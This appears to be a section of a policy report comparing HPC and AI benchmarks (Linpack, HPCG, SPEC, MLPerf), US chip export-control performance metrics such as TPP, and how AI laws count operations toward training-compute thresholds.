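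The original Linpack test solved only 100 equations. Their matrix took up 80 kilobytes, and processors soon had caches large enough to hold it, so the test stopped testing the rest of the machine. The current version, High Performance Linpack (HPL), lets testers choose the number of equations, n. They generally choose as many as fit in memory, because the arithmetic grows with n³ and the data only with n².

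The latest results show the gap between rated and measured performance. LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, achieved 2.198 exaflop/s, about 80% of its theoretical peak of 2.736, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). El Capitan achieved 1.809 exaflop/s, 64% of its peak of about 2.82, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). Although El Capitan has the higher peak, LineShine is more than 20% faster in the test. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reports that LineShine kept its lead in the November 2026 list.

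A list like this includes only machines whose owners submit results. Many of the largest AI clusters are missing, and LineShine first appeared in June 2026, at number one. Only 27 of the 500 systems in the November list were new, the fewest in the list's history.

### HPCG and HPL-MxP

HPL mostly multiplies large matrices, which modern chips do very well. Jack Dongarra, who helped create Linpack, worked with Michael Heroux and Piotr Luszczek on a second test, High Performance Conjugate Gradient (HPCG), because they thought HPL scores had become a poor guide to the speed of scientific applications. In HPCG, each equation involves at most 27 of the unknowns, as in a simulation where each point in space affects only its neighbours.

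This makes memory the bottleneck. For each coefficient, the chip reads an 8-byte number and typically a 4-byte index, then performs one multiplication and one addition. The matrix addition described earlier had the same ratio of two operations per 12 bytes, so memory would again limit an H100 to 0.56 trillion operations per second, or 0.8% of its 64-bit tensor peak of 67 trillion.

Scores on real machines are similarly low. The table combines figures from TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) with HPL scores, in petaflop/s (thousandths of an exaflop/s). Fugaku is a Japanese supercomputer from 2020.

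| System | HPL | HPCG | HPCG as a share of HPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2,198 | 22.00 | 1.0% |
| El Capitan | 1,809 | 17.41 | 1.0% |
| Fugaku | 442 | 16.00 | 3.6% |

Fugaku has less than a quarter of El Capitan's HPL score but 92% of its HPCG score. A simulation that resembles HPCG would run at nearly the same speed on both machines, but the HPL ranking would not show this.

A third test, HPL-MxP, drops the requirement for 64-bit arithmetic but not the requirement for an accurate answer. It relies on iterative refinement, which also works with a pocket calculator that can divide to only one significant digit. To solve 3x = 1:

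1. The calculator gives x ≈ 0.3.
2. The mismatch, worked out exactly, is 1 − 3 × 0.3 = 0.1.
3. Dividing the mismatch by 3 gives about 0.03, so the new estimate is x ≈ 0.33, with a mismatch of 0.01.
4. Another round gives 0.333, and so on.

Each round adds a correct digit, even though each division is accurate to only one digit. For a large system of n equations, the elimination takes 2n³/3 operations and each round of correction takes only about 4n², so a machine can do almost all of the work in a short format. HPL-MxP uses a more robust version of this method. Its score is still based on 2n³/3 operations, and the running time includes the corrections.

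ScienceBlog's *El Capitan supercomputer dominates three global rankings* reports that El Capitan reached 16.7 exaflop/s on HPL-MxP, about nine times its HPL score. *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026), in the Russian publication Открытые системы, still lists it first in November 2026, followed by two other American machines, Aurora with 11.6 exaflop/s and Frontier with 11.4. The test uses equations designed to be easy to solve in low precision, so a high score does not mean that a machine could solve harder equations in the same way.

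El Capitan now has at least five different rates:

| Measure | Arithmetic | Exaflop/s |
|---|---|---|
| HPCG | 64-bit | 0.017 |
| HPL | 64-bit | 1.81 |
| Theoretical peak | 64-bit | 2.82 |
| HPL-MxP | Mixed | 16.7 |
| Theoretical dense peak | 8-bit | 88 |

The highest rate is about 5,000 times the lowest. All the rates are correct, but a rate means little without knowing the calculation and the number format.

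Estimates of training compute that use 6ND count operations as Linpack does, by crediting the number that the standard method requires. Linpack can do this safely because its rules ban methods that need fewer operations. AI developers are free to use such methods, so a definition of training compute has to specify whether it counts nominal operations, which the standard method would require, or the operations actually executed. Linpack also lets anyone quickly confirm that a solution satisfies the equations, but training compute has no equivalent check, because a finished model does not show how many tokens its developer used to train it.

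Requiring 64-bit arithmetic has kept TOP500 scores comparable for more than 30 years, but it has also made them nearly irrelevant to AI. In AMD's tests, the GB300 sustained 1.10 trillion native 64-bit operations per second. A cluster of 100,000 would therefore reach at most 0.11 exaflop/s, one-sixteenth of El Capitan's score. Yet the cluster's peak in BF16, a 16-bit format, would be almost six times El Capitan's. A measure of AI compute permanently based on 16-bit arithmetic could become outdated in the same way if most training moves to 8 or 4 bits.

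### SPEC and the policing of shortcuts

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a consortium that computer makers founded in 1988, bases its scores on running time instead of operation counts. Its tests consist mostly of real programs, such as compilers and simulations. For each program, SPEC divides the running time on a reference machine by the time on the machine under test. The overall score is the geometric mean of these ratios. For ten programs, for example, it is the tenth root of the product of the ten ratios.

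SPEC's first suite, from 1989, had ten programs. One of them, matrix300, did little except multiply 300-by-300 matrices. Each matrix took up 720 kilobytes, far more than a typical workstation's cache could hold, so the processor spent much of its time waiting for memory. Some companies then began using a preprocessor called KAP, which rewrote the program to work on small blocks that fitted in the cache. The processor performed the same multiplications and additions but fetched each number from memory far less often, and matrix300 ran five to ten times as fast.

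A tenfold speedup in one of ten programs raises the geometric mean by 26%, and a fivefold speedup raises it by 17%. Most of a buyer's own programs would not show that gain. *The Difficulty with Kernel Benchmarks*, a textbook account, describes an improved compiler for IBM's Powerstation 550. The compiler needed special settings for matrix300 and a similar program, nasa7, and the testers did not use those settings for the other eight programs.

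Blocking is a legitimate technique that AI software depends on today, but matrix300 gave it far too much weight. SPEC dropped the program from its 1992 suites and later added baseline rules, which it describes as an attempt to stop vendors from applying "all sorts of esoteric compiler technology" to a general test.

SPEC's benchmarks kept developing new weaknesses. One program in the 1992 suites, eqntott, eventually took only three seconds on the fastest machines, so a timing error of a quarter of a second changed its result by 8%. John Mashey, a computer designer who had worked on SPEC's benchmarks, warned in an online discussion that benchmarks get worse over time as compiler writers make "frenzied efforts to crack them" (Mashey (1995), in *gcc as benchmark?*). Later, a quantum-computing simulator called libquantum dominated SPEC's integer scores. *A Detailed Historical and Statistical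 Analysis of the Influence of Hardware Artifacts* (2024) found that no other program in the suite had a comparable influence.

In the most recent large case, SPEC ruled that Intel's compiler sped up one program, xalancbmk, with an optimisation that relied on advance knowledge of its code and data and would rarely help other software. In February 2024, SPEC added a warning to more than 2,000 results from its 2017 suites, according to ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024). Tom's Hardware's *SPEC invalidates 2600 Intel CPU benchmarks* later put the number above 2,600. SPEC stopped publishing results that used the optimisation but left the flagged ones in its database.

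ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* compares two servers with very similar processors. The newer server, which had slightly faster processors and a compiler without the optimisation, won nine of the ten tests but clearly lost xalancbmk. ServeTheHome estimates that the optimisation changes overall scores by a single-digit percentage. That is smaller than the matrix300 effect, but it still implies a large distortion in one program, because if only xalancbmk sped up, it would have to run 63% faster to raise the overall score by 5%. The ruling came after Intel had already removed the optimisation from its 2023 compiler.

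SPEC's rules for the 2026 suites now include a test for such cases. They ban any "benchmark special", a method so narrowly tuned to a SPEC program that it would not reasonably help independent software. A compiler that recognises a SPEC program by its name clearly breaks the rule. It counts in the vendor's favour if the method speeds up part of at least one independently written, real-world program by more than 1.75%, based on the median of ten runs with the method on and ten with it off. If the evidence is mixed or inconclusive, SPEC applies more subjective criteria.

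SPEC also has rules on tuning and disclosure. Every vendor has to publish a "base" score, for which it compiles all programs written in a given language with the same settings. It may add a "peak" score, which is also measured, not theoretical, and which allows separate settings for each program. Readers can then see how much special tuning contributed. The hardware and software have to be available to ordinary customers. Anyone who publishes an estimated score has to write "est." next to the number, as a footnote is not enough.

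SPEC is also more flexible than the TOP500 about arithmetic. Its rules do not require IEEE 754, the usual standard for 32- and 64-bit floating-point numbers, but a program's output must match the expected output, usually within a set tolerance. Vendors may not use compiler settings that replace the program's data types with shorter ones. In practice, few unusual formats would pass, because the programs come from applications written for standard formats.

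Even carefully chosen test programs can perform differently from the software they represent. *Adaptation Fidelity of SPEC CPU2026* (2026) compared 23 of the new tests with the original applications on the same processor. Most ran at nearly the same speed, but SPEC's version of the database program SQLite ran at 1.44 times the speed of the original, and its version of the chess program Stockfish ran at 0.62 times. The faster versions were faster mostly because disk access and similar delays had been removed. These differences came from SPEC's own rules, since it had changed the programs to make them portable and to focus on computation.

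SPEC's experience suggests that a measure of training compute needs a general definition of a shortcut and someone with the authority to rule on new ones, because no list of banned shortcuts will stay complete. It would also be easy to apply SPEC's treatment of estimates to a chart of training totals by marking every estimated figure at its data point.

Enforcement is harder to transfer. SPEC has no independent auditors and relies on peer review and on rivals being able to buy the same machine and repeat the test. Nobody can cheaply repeat a training run of 10²⁶ operations to check the total. The incentives also differ, because a vendor tunes a system for a benchmark to get a higher score, whereas a developer near a legal threshold would benefit from a lower count. The shortcut to watch for would therefore be leaving work out of the count.

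### MLPerf Training

MLPerf Training measures how long a system takes to train a given model to a set quality, such as a certain loss on unseen text. MLCommons, an industry consortium, publishes the times in *Benchmark Suite Results* and releases new rounds about twice a year. Because training involves randomness, testers run each test several times, drop the fastest and slowest runs, and average the rest.

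Each round has two divisions. In the closed division, everyone trains the same model on the same data, with limited freedom to adjust settings such as the batch size. This makes it the division for comparing hardware and software. In the open division, testers may change the model or the training method, so a faster time can come from a better algorithm.

MLPerf's closed division lets testers use any number format on a pre-approved list, and others with permission. If a format damages training, the run either fails to reach the target quality or takes longer to reach it. For example, a 4-bit run that processes tokens twice as fast as a BF16 run but needs 45% more of them finishes only 1.38 times as fast. The measured time therefore includes the effect of low precision on training quality, which is left out when operations in all formats are counted equally.

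Nvidia submitted the first results from training in FP4 in November 2025, in round v5.1. Nvidia (2025) reports that the fastest time for Llama 3.1 405B in that round was 10 minutes, on 5,120 Blackwell chips. The next round, v6.0, added two mixture-of-experts models, DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss 20B. In that round the GB300 was up to 1.6 times as fast as the GB200 with the same number of chips. 快科技's *MLPerf 6.0训练榜单公布* (2026) attributes this to NVFP4, more memory and a higher power limit, so the result does not isolate the gain from the format.

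The latest round, v6.1, came out on November 16, 2026 and was the first to include Nvidia's Rubin chip. Nvidia (2026) compares its speed per chip with the GB300's:

| Test | Number of chips | Rubin's speed relative to the GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion parameters | 1,024 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters, reinforcement learning | 64 | 1.4 |
| gpt-oss, 20 billion parameters | 64 | 1.6 |
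| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 72 | 1.6 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters, fine-tuning | 72 | 1.5 |
| FLUX.1, image generation | 72 | 1.5 |
| DLRMv4, recommendations | 128 | 1.4 |

Rubin's dense peak is 1.6 times the GB300's in BF16, 2.3 times in FP4 and 3.5 times in FP8. The measured gains of 1.4 to 2 times are well below the FP8 and FP4 ratios. The engineer who assessed Rubin predicted similar gains, 1.5 to 2 times, for unmodified workloads.

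Google (2026) published ten results in the same round, some on Ironwood and some on Nvidia chips. These results are a much fairer basis for judging Ironwood than the comparison with El Capitan, because every system in the closed division must train the same model to the same quality.

### What a training time leaves out

MLPerf's tests are tiny compared with real training runs. In v6.1, 1,024 GB300s trained DeepSeek-V3 to the target in 8.03 minutes. Nvidia reports that each GB300 performs 1,635 trillion useful operations per second on this model in MXFP8. At that rate, the test took about 8 × 10²⁰ operations, enough to train on 3.6 billion tokens. DeepSeek's own pretraining run, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, took about 4,000 times as many operations.

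A number format can do well in MLPerf's short tests and still fail in a long training run. Low precision can cause problems that appear only later in training, such as the divergence that Agrusa and colleagues saw after 300 billion tokens.

Some of the tests are so short that they resemble eqntott. The fastest fine-tuning time for Llama 2 70B was 0.4 minutes in both v5.1 and v6.0. Timing starts when the system first reads the training data, so it excludes most of the start-up work. A run of a few minutes also can't capture the failures and restarts that slow long runs such as Beam's.

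A shorter training time also does not mean less computing. Nvidia (2026) reports that 8,192 GB300s took 2.02 minutes to train DeepSeek-V3 in v6.0. That system had eight times as many chips as the one in the 1,024-chip result but was only four times as fast, so it used about 16,500 chip-minutes instead of 8,200. Some of the extra chip time probably went to communication and to the additional tokens that larger batches can require. The two results come from different rounds, so software improvements may also account for part of the difference.

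Vendors tune heavily for these tests. After submitting its v6.1 results, Nvidia reran three of them with newer software and got faster times on the same Rubin hardware. MLCommons has not verified the reruns. Its official results are peer reviewed (insideHPC, *MLCommons Releases MLPerf AI Training v5.1 Results*, 2025), but reviewers check whether a submission follows the rules, not whether an ordinary customer could match it. MLCommons also lets each company describe its own results in up to 300 words, but says in *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026) that it does not endorse these descriptions. MLPerf Training has no direct equivalent of SPEC's base score to show how much of a result comes from special tuning.

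The choice of tests and participants limits MLPerf further. Systems with Nvidia chips accounted for 80% of the closed-division submissions in v6.1, and no other company's chips have results in all seven tests. The tests also change quickly to keep up with the field, and only three of the seven from November 2025 were still in use a year later. This makes MLPerf a poor source for long trends. The TOP500 provides a long trend, but in a kind of arithmetic that AI hardly uses.

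The larger difficulty for training totals is that MLPerf needs a target quality that many systems can reach. The developer of a new leading model usually wants the best model it can get, and perhaps no one else has trained a model of the same quality to compare it with. MLPerf times also do not include an operation count, so they cannot directly replace a training total.

MLPerf's method would be better suited to measuring r, the exchange rate between number formats. The benchmark could train the same model to the same quality in BF16, FP8 and FP4 and report how many tokens each run needed, which would give r directly. The test would have to be much longer than it is now. At the speed of the 1,024-chip result, training DeepSeek-V3 on 300 billion tokens would take about 11 hours, and a large chip maker could easily afford such a run.

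## How export rules measure the performance of chips

MLPerf results exist only for systems that somebody has already built and tuned. Export officials often have to decide before a chip goes on sale, so they calculate its performance from its specifications. The United States has used three formulas for this since 1991, and they treat number formats very differently.

### From word length to 64-bit arithmetic

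The United States and its Cold War allies adopted Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP) in 1991. It multiplied a processor's operation rate by a factor for word length, the number of bits in each number:

factor = 1/3 + bits/96

The unit was a million theoretical operations per second, or Mtops. A 64-bit operation counted as 1, a 32-bit operation as 2/3, a 16-bit operation as 1/2 and an 8-bit operation as about 0.42. If a processor supported several word lengths, its highest result counted. When processors shared memory, the first counted in full and each of the others at 75%.

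Ordinary computers soon reached the limits. In 1999, the Power Mac G4 desktop computer exceeded an export limit, and Apple's advertisements joked that the US government had classified it as a weapon. That limit had been 2,000 Mtops in 1996 for military buyers in countries such as China and Russia. By 2002, it was 190,000 Mtops for all buyers in those countries.

Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) replaced CTP in 2006. It counts only floating-point operations on numbers of 64 bits or more:

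APP = sum over all processors of (weight × 64-bit operation rate)

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers, and 0.3 for all other processors. The unit is the weighted teraflop, a trillion weighted operations per second.

The table shows the H100's values under both formulas and under the current measure, total processing performance (TPP), which is the operation rate multiplied by the bit length. The CTP values leave out that formula's detailed timing rules, and the APP values use the weight for non-vector processors. Rates, CTP and APP are in trillions per second.

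| H100 arithmetic | Dense peak | CTP | APP | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 67 | 67 | 20 | 4,288 |
| BF16 | 989 | 495 | 0 | 15,824 |
| FP8 | 1,979 | 825 | 0 | 15,832 |

A chip would get a higher CTP for supporting short formats. Moving from BF16 to FP8 doubles the H100's operation rate but lowers the word-length factor by only a sixth, so CTP rises by two thirds. APP, by contrast, leaves out almost everything an AI chip does. Rubin's native 64-bit peak gives it an APP of about 10, and AMD's MI455X has an APP of 1.5. Both would rank below the H100 on APP, although they are at least four times as fast in BF16.

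Export rules still use APP for computers in general. The United States raised the APP limit in 2016 (the rule is on vLex), and an August 2026 copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile mentions APP in the requirements for licence applications.

### Total processing performance

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, introduced a separate measure for AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula as

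TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

A chip's TPP is 2 × MacTOPS × the bit length of the operation. MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate computations the chip can perform per second, in trillions. The formula multiplies by 2 because each computation is counted as two operations, as in datasheets. The H100 can perform 989.5 trillion of these computations per second in FP8, an 8-bit format, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832.

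The regulation defines bit length as that of the longer of the two numbers being multiplied. A chip that multiplies 4-bit weights by 16-bit activations therefore has a bit length of 16 for that operation, even if it adds the products in FP32. If a chip supports several formats, its TPP is the highest value that any of them gives. For chips that can process both sparse and dense matrices, TPP is based on "the values for processing of dense matrices (e.g., without sparsity)". Counting 2:4 sparsity would double the H100's TPP to 31,664.

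BIS assumes that the rate is the highest one the manufacturer claims in its documents. This discourages companies from declaring a lower figure to officials than they advertise to customers, but it also makes the result depend on the manufacturer's published figures. For example, Nvidia rates the GB200 about 11% higher than the B200, so the GB200 has a TPP of 40,000 and the B200 has 36,000, although the chips are of the same generation.

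### When halving the bits does not double the rate

If halving the bits doubles the rate, the two changes cancel and every format gives about the same TPP. The next table shows how closely this holds for the dense peaks given earlier.

| TPP by format | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 | INT8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,824 | 15,832 | – | 15,832 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 36,000 |
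| Nvidia B300 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 54,000 | 1,504 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 64,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 | 2,000 |
| AMD MI455X | 80,000 | 160,800 | 161,200 | 40,000 |

The rule that the highest value counts is essential for controlling the newer chips. The regulation can require a licence only for chips with a TPP of at least 1,600, and the B300 would fall below that limit if BIS measured chips only in INT8.

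Under the same rule, the B300 also gets a performance rating 1.5 times the B200's because of its faster FP4 arithmetic, an effect already seen in the price trends. Nvidia could reduce the B300's TPP to 36,000 by slowing its FP4 arithmetic, without slowing training in BF16 or FP8. Similarly, Rubin's TPP would fall from 140,000 to 64,000 if Nvidia limited its FP8 rate to twice its BF16 rate and its FP4 rate to four times its BF16 rate.

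Adding a shorter format also doesn't raise a chip's TPP if halving the bit length only doubles the speed, as it usually does. A B200 without FP4 would have the same TPP, even though the chip can perform twice as many operations per second in FP4 as in FP8. Whether this is a flaw depends on how useful the extra operations are. TPP counts a 4-bit operation as a quarter of a 16-bit one, but the training experiments described earlier suggest a value of 0.6 to 0.7 for models of around 8 billion parameters. If that holds more widely, a chip running in FP4 could do 2.4 to 2.8 times as much training as a BF16-only chip with the same TPP, assuming equal utilisation. In practice, utilisation tends to be much lower in FP4.

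The choice of format can also change estimates of national capacity. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report from a Washington think tank, compared how much of the AI computing power produced in 2026 the United States and China would each have without exports or smuggling. It estimated that the United States would have 21 times as much as China if Nvidia's Blackwell chips were measured in FP8, and 49 times as much if they were measured in FP4.

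### Chips designed to the limits

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip like Nvidia's needed an export licence if it could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips and had a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800. TPP is the chip's operation rate, in trillions per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operations. The A100 met both conditions, with a transfer rate of exactly 600 gigabytes per second and a TPP of 4,992.

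Nvidia responded with the A800, an A100 with its transfer rate cut to 400 gigabytes per second. It then made the H800 by cutting the H100's transfer rate from 900 to 400. Because the H800 kept its full speed in BF16 and FP8, its TPP was 3.3 times the limit. The cut slowed communication, but DeepSeek still trained DeepSeek-V3 on H800s.

BIS replaced these criteria a year later, as the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) records. The new version dropped the transfer rate and added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic in square millimetres. As the regulation stood in February 2025, it set these limits for chips designed or marketed for data centres:

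| TPP | The limits cover the chip if its performance density is |
|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any value |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 or more |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 or more |
| Below 1,600 | never |

Without the density limits, a company could divide a powerful chip into several small ones and sell them together. The H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres and a density of 19.4. A quarter of an H100 would have a TPP of 3,958, which is below 4,800, but its density would still be 19.4. To escape the limits, a piece of an H100 would have to be smaller than about 82 square millimetres, a tenth of the original. A buyer would then have to connect ten chips to match one H100.

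A large chip can also stay within the limits if it is slow for its size. It would need more than 3,000 square millimetres of logic, or almost four H100s' worth, if its TPP were just below 4,800, but 750 square millimetres would be enough if its TPP were just below 2,400. Adding cheap, older silicon to a chip does not help, because the area includes only logic made with modern, non-planar transistors.

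Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under these limits. It has the same 814-square-millimetre die as the H100, with much of the arithmetic hardware disabled, and a BF16 peak of 148 trillion operations per second. Its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, just under 2,400, and its performance density is 2.9, under 3.2.

Consumer chips are exempt from the density limits but not from the total processing performance (TPP) limit of 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card has a TPP of about 5,285. Nvidia made the RTX 4090 D for China, with a TPP of about 4,710.

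The H20 is weaker than the H100 in arithmetic but has more memory bandwidth, at 4 terabytes per second compared with 3.35. In the roofline model, the H20 needs only 37 operations per byte to reach its BF16 peak, compared with 295 for the H100. This is why it can keep up with the H100 in some inference work, but a measure based only on operations does not account for memory bandwidth.

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, the rate at which it transfers data to other chips, or a combination of the two. According to IFP, the government later approved H20 exports only in limited quantities.

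BIS had already restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory used in AI chips, in December 2024. That limit is also a density, set at 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of the memory package. All the high-bandwidth memory in production at the time exceeded it. But the limit does not apply to memory in the same package as a processor, so it would not have stopped exports of the H20.

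### The H200 decision

According to JD Supra, President Trump announced on December 8, 2025, that the United States would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in exchange for a 25% fee. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. IFP wrote in a report published the day before the announcement that both chips exceed the export limits on TPP by almost ten times. That is true of the lowest limit, 1,600, but they exceed the main limit, 4,800, by only 3.3 times.

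The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned the announcement into a rule on January 15. The chips still require a licence, but BIS now reviews applications case by case, instead of presuming that it will refuse them, if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

The H200 has a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. The MI325X comes much closer to the limits, with a TPP of about 20,800 and a bandwidth of 6,000, according to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*. The definition of total memory bandwidth covers memory inside and outside the chip's package, so a designer can't avoid the limit by moving memory to a separate package.

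The number format could decide whether a chip qualifies. Nvidia had reportedly planned a chip for China called the B30A, with half the performance of a B300, but Trump refused to allow its export. Half of the B300's TPP is 27,000 in FP4 but 18,000 in BF16 or FP8. The highest value counts, so the B30A would exceed the limit of 21,000. Without the extra FP4 speed, it would be under the limit, and its memory bandwidth of about 4,000 gigabytes per second would also qualify.

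But the January rule has other conditions that make it hard to design a chip for the new limits. The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. A company's exports of the chip to China and Macau, measured in total TPP, may not exceed half of what it has shipped of that chip to US customers. A chip made only for China would have no US shipments, so its quota would be zero.

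An independent US laboratory must also test a sample from every shipment to confirm the TPP, memory bandwidth and other specifications. The exporter must explain any changes to the specifications since launch. This is much stricter than relying on the manufacturer's brochure, but a laboratory can confirm a theoretical peak only indirectly because real calculations fall short of it.

### Limits on whole data centres

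Limits on single chips don't prevent a buyer from accumulating many of them or renting them abroad. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, BIS had held since 2009 that export controls did not cover giving customers remote access to computing power. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 narrows this exception.

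Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12,000,000 TPP in total to certain foreign-linked companies. These are companies with headquarters or a parent company in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the limit also applies to several data centres together if networks link them into a single system. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops.

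The same rule requires licences for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for US-owned companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the agency had never enforced. Export Compliance Daily reported that the AI Diffusion Rule exempted small orders of up to 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year. That is about 1,700 H100s.

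An earlier proposal measured clusters in operations per second instead. In September 2024, BIS proposed that US companies report any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations per second "for AI training, without sparsity", according to the text archived by ETO AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies. TPP also excludes sparsity. The 2023 executive order behind the proposal used the same threshold but did not mention sparsity.

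The proposal did not specify a number format, however. It counted any "integer or floating-point operations", which leaves a wide range of possible readings for newer chips:

| Chip | Number of chips that exceeds 12,000,000 TPP | Number that exceeds 10²⁰ operations per second in BF16 | The same in the fastest dense format |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 758 | 101,000 | 51,000 |
| B300 | 223 | 44,000 | 7,400 |
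| Rubin | 86 | 25,000 | 2,900 |

The words "for AI training" might have excluded formats that developers use only to run models. But Nvidia presents Rubin's dense FP4 peak as a training rate, so a cluster of 2,900 Rubin chips could have crossed the limit. A company that trained only in BF16 could have argued that it didn't need to report a cluster of fewer than 25,000 Rubin chips. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, before BIS had finalised the proposal.

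TPP avoids most of this ambiguity, but it still treats chip generations differently. The 86 Rubin chips have the same peak FP8 performance as 758 H100s but less than half the peak BF16 performance. The November limit therefore allows a customer who trains in BF16 less than half as much peak compute with Rubin chips as with H100s.

### From a rate limit to a limit on total operations

Total training compute depends on a cluster's rate, its utilisation and how long it runs, so a limit on the rate alone does not cap the total. In BF16, 12,000,000 TPP corresponds to 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. At 40% utilisation, a cluster with that rate would perform 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, about 6% of the total for Llama 3.1 405B. It would take about four years to reach Llama's total. The 2024 proposal set a much higher cluster limit of 10²⁰ operations per second. At 40% utilisation, a cluster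 at that limit would take 29 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, the total above which the proposal required companies to report a training run.

Some of the definitions behind TPP would also work for training totals. A law could count a multiply-accumulate as two operations, exclude skipped multiplications by zero, and determine an operation's format from the numbers being multiplied, not from the running sum. BIS also gives a worked example in which a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with either 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second or 300 trillion 16-bit ones. A similar example for a training run would prevent many disagreements over counting.

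Multiplying by bit length is much harder to justify for a training run's total operations than for a chip's peak rate. A chip usually has a higher rate at fewer bits, so its TPP stays about the same. But 6ND gives the same number of operations in every format, so a training run's total multiplied by bit length falls with the bit length. For Llama 3.1 405B, it would be 6.1 × 10²⁶ in BF16 and 3.0 × 10²⁶ in FP8. A developer could halve its regulated total by switching to FP8, which trains almost equally well. The rule of counting the highest value is also unnecessary for a completed run, since the developer knows which formats it used.

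Export limits also show how quickly companies adjust to a fixed number. The A800, H20 and RTX 4090 D all reached the market within about a year of the rules they were designed to satisfy. BIS responded by adding other criteria, such as density and memory bandwidth, and by tying exports to US sales. Developers could adjust more easily to a threshold for training runs, because they could plan to end a run just below it without designing a new product.

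The main TPP limit has stayed at 4,800 since 2022, when it was just below the A100's performance, and Rubin's TPP is now 29 times the limit. The SCALE Act, a bill that ChinaTalk describes, would instead set a moving limit, at 110% of the performance of the best chips China can make at scale. BIS said in its proposal (Federal Register, 2024) that it expected to update the technical conditions as technology advanced. Regulators can use published chip specifications to update an export limit, but to update a limit on total training compute they would need figures that most leading developers keep secret.

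## How laws count operations toward training-compute thresholds

A training-compute threshold places duties on a developer once the operations used to train a model exceed a fixed total. The EU AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and laws in California, New York and Illinois set one of 10²⁶. None of these laws contains a rule on number formats. The European Commission has published detailed counting rules for the EU's threshold, but the state laws leave the method to the developer.

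### Four laws and two thresholds

| Law | Threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ floating-point operations | Duties apply since August 2, 2025, with fines from August 2, 2026 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
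| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Takes effect on January 1, 2027, with audits from 2028 |

Under the EU AI Act, training compute above 10²⁵ floating-point operations creates a presumption that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Its developer then has to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that a developer can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, and that the Commission can impose the same duties on a model below the threshold.

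California, New York and Illinois share one definition of a frontier model. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, defines it as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use almost the same words. The heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

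Taken literally, the EU's wording leaves out training in integer formats such as INT8. This makes little difference now, because FP8 and the common 4-bit training formats are all floating-point.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it on March 27, 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed on July 6, 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies yearly independent audits as the law's main addition to the other two laws. Only a developer with a model trained using more than 10²⁶ operations needs an auditor, so the audits will not catch a developer that wrongly puts its total below the threshold.

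McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* traces the 10²⁶ figure to the revoked US executive order of 2023. A later federal order set up a voluntary scheme for frontier models, but it gave no compute figure and left the definition to the director of the National Security Agency (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*). As of early December 2026, Congress had passed none of the three major proposals before it (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). The binding US thresholds are therefore in state law.

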